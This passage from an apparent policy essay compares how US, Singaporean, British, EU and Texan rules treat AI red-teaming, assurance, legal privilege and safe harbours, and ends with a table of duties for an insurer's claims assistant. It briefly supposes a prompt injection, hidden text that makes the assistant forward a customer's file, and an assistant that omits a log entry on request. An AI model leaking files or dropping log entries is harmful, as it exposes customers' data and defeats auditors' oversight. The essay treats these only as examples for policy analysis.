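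The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general expectations about risk management still apply to the excluded tools, and KPMG notes that supervisors can criticise weak risk management if it leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. However, the guidance does not specify how much red-teaming is enough for a chatbot. The regulators planned to ask the industry for information about AI before deciding on further measures.

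The guidelines of 7 October 2026 from Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), apply to all financial institutions, including insurers, and to all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations. Institutions should establish clear accountability, manage risks throughout a system's life, manage risks from other companies' AI, and match their effort to the risk.

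CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains that institutions answer for AI in their services even if someone else developed or runs it. An insurer in Singapore therefore could not blame the software company for a leak, which gives it a strong reason to demand test results before it signs a contract.

The guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability apply a year later (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*; Digital Policy Alert). The 2025 draft included testing and cybersecurity in the life-cycle controls (Simmons & Simmons, 2026, *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). If the final text keeps that arrangement, institutions will have to assign responsibility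 for AI a year before they have to meet the expectations on testing. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

The American regulators have avoided setting rules that might soon be out of date, but have left each bank to invent its own standard. MAS's broad principles should last longer than a list of tests, though they leave a lot to the judgement of its supervisors. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as less prescriptive than the AI Act but still detailed enough to require major work. The Singaporean approach is more useful to an insurer buying a claims assistant today because it at least establishes who is responsible.

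### British and Singaporean plans for outside testers

Supervisors who rely on outside assurance need to know which testers are competent. The UK has so far left AI mostly to its existing regulators and hopes a market in independent assurance will support them. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, identifies four obstacles: uneven quality, a shortage of skills, assurers' poor access to information about the systems they assess, and too little innovation. The government planned to convene experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need, and to work out what information companies should give them. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

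The roadmap favours eventually certifying individual professionals but treats accrediting assurance firms as premature, partly because the technical standards accreditors would apply are still immature. Singapore's technology regulator, by contrast, introduced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October, along with a guide to testing agents, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

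The British caution is reasonable, since there is no agreement on what a competent test must include. But while Britain waits, unqualified firms can sell tests. Singapore could reduce the risk of accrediting weak firms by giving each applicant a product with known flaws and counting how many it finds.

### When a finding becomes evidence against the company

All these rules encourage or require companies to keep written records. Suppose a tester records in March that hidden text can make the claims assistant forward a customer's file, a manager accepts the risk in April, and a fraudster steals a file in June. The record proves that the company looked for the flaw, but also that it knew about the flaw and released the product anyway.

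Some American judges use a simple formula to decide whether a company was careless. A company is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If restricting the mail server costs £10,000 and there is a 5% chance of a £1 million loss, the expected loss is £50,000 and the company should have paid for the restriction. The red-team report gives the victim's lawyer evidence for P.

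A cynical manager might therefore prefer not to test. The main argument against this is that courts usually ask what a company should have known, as well as what it knew. Prompt injection is so widely documented that a vendor could hardly claim not to know about it. Ignorance is a better defence for a fault that nobody has described before, such as an assistant that omits a log entry when a user asks it to. So the legal risk of testing is greatest for new kinds of flaws, which companies need red teams to find.

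Having no records can also expose a company to liability. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability applies to software. If a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company does not. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but a stolen address alone would probably not qualify.

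### Privilege, confidentiality and safe harbours

Companies often try to protect findings through legal privilege, which lets them keep courts and opponents from seeing certain communications with lawyers and documents prepared for a lawsuit. Supporters argue that engineers speak more openly to a lawyer if their words can't be used against the company, and that lawyers give better advice when they know about the most serious problems.

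The protection is weaker than many managers assume. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give its opponents in a data-breach lawsuit a security firm's report, even though lawyers had commissioned the report. The judge found that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway, and the bank had already shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. A routine red-team report, written before anyone expects a lawsuit, would be even harder to protect. A company also can't normally show a regulator the favourable parts of a privileged report and withhold the rest.

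Legal privilege can also make products less safe. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) draws on interviews by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods with more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a report. The study covers breaches rather than tests before release, but in both cases engineers can't repair a flaw if they never receive a written finding.

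The retailer Target used a better arrangement after a data breach. One team investigated for ordinary business purposes while a separate team helped the lawyers prepare for litigation, and in 2015 another American court protected most of the second team's work from disclosure. The software company could likewise keep a factual record of each finding and repair, and separately ask its lawyers whether the flaw creates a legal duty.

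Confidentiality is a milder protection, in which a company shares findings with a customer or regulator who agrees not to publish them. It keeps instructions for exploiting a flaw away from attackers until the flaw is fixed, and companies will probably tell regulators more if competitors can't read the reports. California exempts its safety incident reports from public-records requests for similar reasons. But secrecy prevents other companies from learning that they have the same flaw. The argument for secrecy is much weaker after a repair, so regulators could then publish a summary without naming the company.

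A Texas law on AI that took effect in January 2026 includes a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability if a company meets stated conditions. A company can avoid liability for some violations that it discovers through its own adversarial testing or red-teaming. The same protection can apply to violations found through an internal review if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. Companies therefore have less reason to avoid testing for fear of what they might find.

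Critics of safe harbours worry that companies will do only what the conditions require, like the Chinese retailer that aimed to be "second least" compliant with its regulators. A company might also run a quick test, file the result and keep selling the product. A good safe harbour would protect only companies that repaired the flaws they found by a set deadline, and it would not reduce victims' compensation. With those conditions, the case for a safe harbour is fairly strong, because the public gains more from a repaired flaw than from a fine for one the company had no reason to look for.

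Outside researchers need protection as well, since a company may close their accounts or threaten to sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to do this to anyone who tests in good faith and follows rules for reporting flaws. A vendor loses little by making this promise, since criminals will attack the claims assistant with or without permission. Without the promise, honest researchers may stay away.

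### Duties for the claims assistant

If the insurer uses the assistant in the EU for car claims, the first six rows of this table apply now. The last three would apply from 2 December 2027 if the insurer also used the assistant for something high-risk, such as pricing health insurance.

| Duty | Evidence | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Test security measures (GDPR) | Attack logs, repairs and retests, with the version of each | Software company for the product; insurer for its own database connection |
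| Assess the risks to people's data (GDPR) | Impact assessment, privacy findings and the signed decision on residual risk | Insurer |
| Report a data breach, normally within 72 hours (GDPR) | Time of discovery, list of files opened and a copy of the notice | Insurer, using prompt notice from the software company |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (AI Act) | The wording of the notice and sample replies that contain it | Software company |
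| Support staff's understanding of AI (AI Act) | Training materials and attendance records | Each company for its own staff |
| Support sales claims with evidence (consumer and advertising law) | The test report behind each claim | Software company |
| Manage risk and test before sale (AI Act, high-risk only) | Thresholds set in advance and signed test reports, kept for ten years | Software company |
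| Keep automatic logs for at least six months (AI Act, high-risk only) | Record of each query, file opened and reply | Whichever company controls the logs |
| Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days (AI Act, high-risk only) | Incident report, investigation and corrective action | Software company, after notice from the insurer if the insurer finds the incident first |
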